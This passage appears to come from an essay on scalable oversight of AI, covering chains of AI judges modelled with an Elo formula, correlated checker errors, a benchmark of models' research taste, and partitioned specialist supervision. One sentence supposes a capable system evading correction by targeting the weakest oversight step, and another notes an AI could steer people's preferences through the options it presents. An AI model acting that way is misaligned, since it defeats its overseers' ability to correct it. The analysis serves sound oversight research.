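Shorter chains are not necessarily better, since each step then has to bridge a larger gap in ability. The Elo formula from chess can illustrate the trade-off. Suppose an overseer succeeds with probability

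1 / (1 + 10^((gap − advantage)/400))

where the gap is how many rating points stronger the other system is, and the advantage reflects how much easier checking is than producing. The table uses invented figures, a total gap of 1,200 points between the person and the strongest AI and an advantage of 400 points at each step.

| Number of steps | Gap at each step | Success at each step | Success of the whole chain |
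|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 400 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 6 | 200 | 76% | 19% |
| 12 | 100 | 85% | 14% |

Six steps work better than one or twelve, but the chain still fails four times out of five. Increasing the advantage from 400 to 800 points would help much more, raising the success rate of a six-step chain to 83%. How well such chains work therefore depends on how quickly oversight gets worse as the gap in ability widens, which Engels and colleagues studied in 2025.

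Real steps are also unlikely to be independent. If all ten steps in the earlier example failed on the same 5% of cases, the chain would work 95% of the time instead of 60%. But when it failed, every check would agree, so nobody would have a reason to look again. Shared errors also make adding checkers less useful. Three independent checkers that each miss 10% of faults would all miss the same fault only one time in a thousand. If they always miss the same faults, together they miss one in ten, as a single checker would. Replacing people with a second AI can make this worse, because two models' errors tend to overlap more than a person's and a model's, as they did in Shi and colleagues' study.

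A mistake early in the chain could do lasting damage, because a flawed judge may pass its flaw on to the system it helps to train. Later judges could sometimes correct the flaw, and people could keep checking a sample of the work at every step. But a capable system trying to avoid correction would target the weakest step, so the average success rate across steps would be misleading.

AI judges are also still unreliable on some questions that matter for such a chain. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. On 92 pairs where experienced researchers felt confident, Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% agreement between people and about 50% from guessing. With so few pairs, its score could easily be five points too high or too low. Agreeing with researchers also doesn't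 prove a model right, since they may share mistaken tastes. But a developer who wanted Fable 5 to help decide how to make its successor safe would have had little evidence that its judgement was good enough.

### Specialists who rule out wrong answers

People can divide up the evaluation of a piece of work, so no one has to judge all of it. A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be certain that the problem isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses this kind of partial knowledge to measure an AI's accuracy on questions that none of the specialists could answer alone.

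Each question has *K* possible answers, and each answer belongs to one specialist's field. The researchers pick a specialist at random and ask only whether the answer in that field is correct. When the specialist says no, they record whether the AI had chosen the rejected answer. If *q* is the share of these questions on which the AI avoided the rejected answer, its estimated accuracy is

accuracy = (*K* − 1) × *q* − (*K* − 2)

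For example, suppose each question has four options and the AI answers 70 out of 100 questions correctly. The specialist rejects one of the three wrong options at random, so the rejected option is the AI's choice on about 10 of the 30 questions it gets wrong. The AI's answer differs from the rejected option on about 90 of the 100 questions, and the formula gives 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7, the AI's true accuracy.

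A rejection contains less information than the right answer, so the method needs more labels. To estimate accuracy *A* as precisely as with ordinary answers, it needs 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* times as many labels. This is about 3.9 times as many in the example, and would be about 27 times with 20 options. Yin and colleagues tested the method on existing benchmarks, including medical and financial questions. They also used the estimates to guide an automatic search for better AI agents, and the agents improved.

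The method lets a group evaluate work beyond any of its members, without anyone having to learn more. This is a real objection to the pessimist's argument, which is about what one person can learn. However, the method works only if the specialists' rejections are correct and one of the listed answers is right. The formula also magnifies errors in *q*, so with ten options, an error of one percentage point shifts the estimated accuracy by nine points. Most AI work doesn't come as a list of options that each belong to one field. A hospital plan might satisfy the surgeon, the architect and the accountant separately but fail because of how its parts interact, which none of them was responsible for checking. Specialists also can't help once the AI's work in their own fields is beyond the best of them.

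### What may stay with people

Even if AI surpassed people at every kind of checking, people might keep the role of saying what they want and what a result is for. OpenAI reports that its staff still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to deploy a system. TasteVal doesn't test how well models choose which problems are worth solving, and METR's staff found no use for the evaluations that models designed. But these are facts about current models, and if choosing good problems is a skill, AI may come to do that better than people too.

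People can know what they want without having the skill to produce it. Suppose a city asks an AI to redesign its bus network. Engineers may be unable to follow how the AI arrived at its plan, but residents can still say whether they would rather walk further to a stop or wait longer for a bus. An AI might predict their answers accurately, but the prediction would be right only because it matched what the residents wanted, so they would still set the standard for the plan. They could also judge much of the outcome by using the buses.

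This role requires some understanding. Residents cannot weigh a harm that nobody has told them about, such as when a plan saves money by cutting services that few people use but some depend on. They may also discover what they want only by seeing the options, and an AI that selects and describes those options can influence their preferences. In Anthropic's trial, analysts mostly sided with their agent on choices that included how to measure the farming programme's success, which depends partly on what the programme was for.
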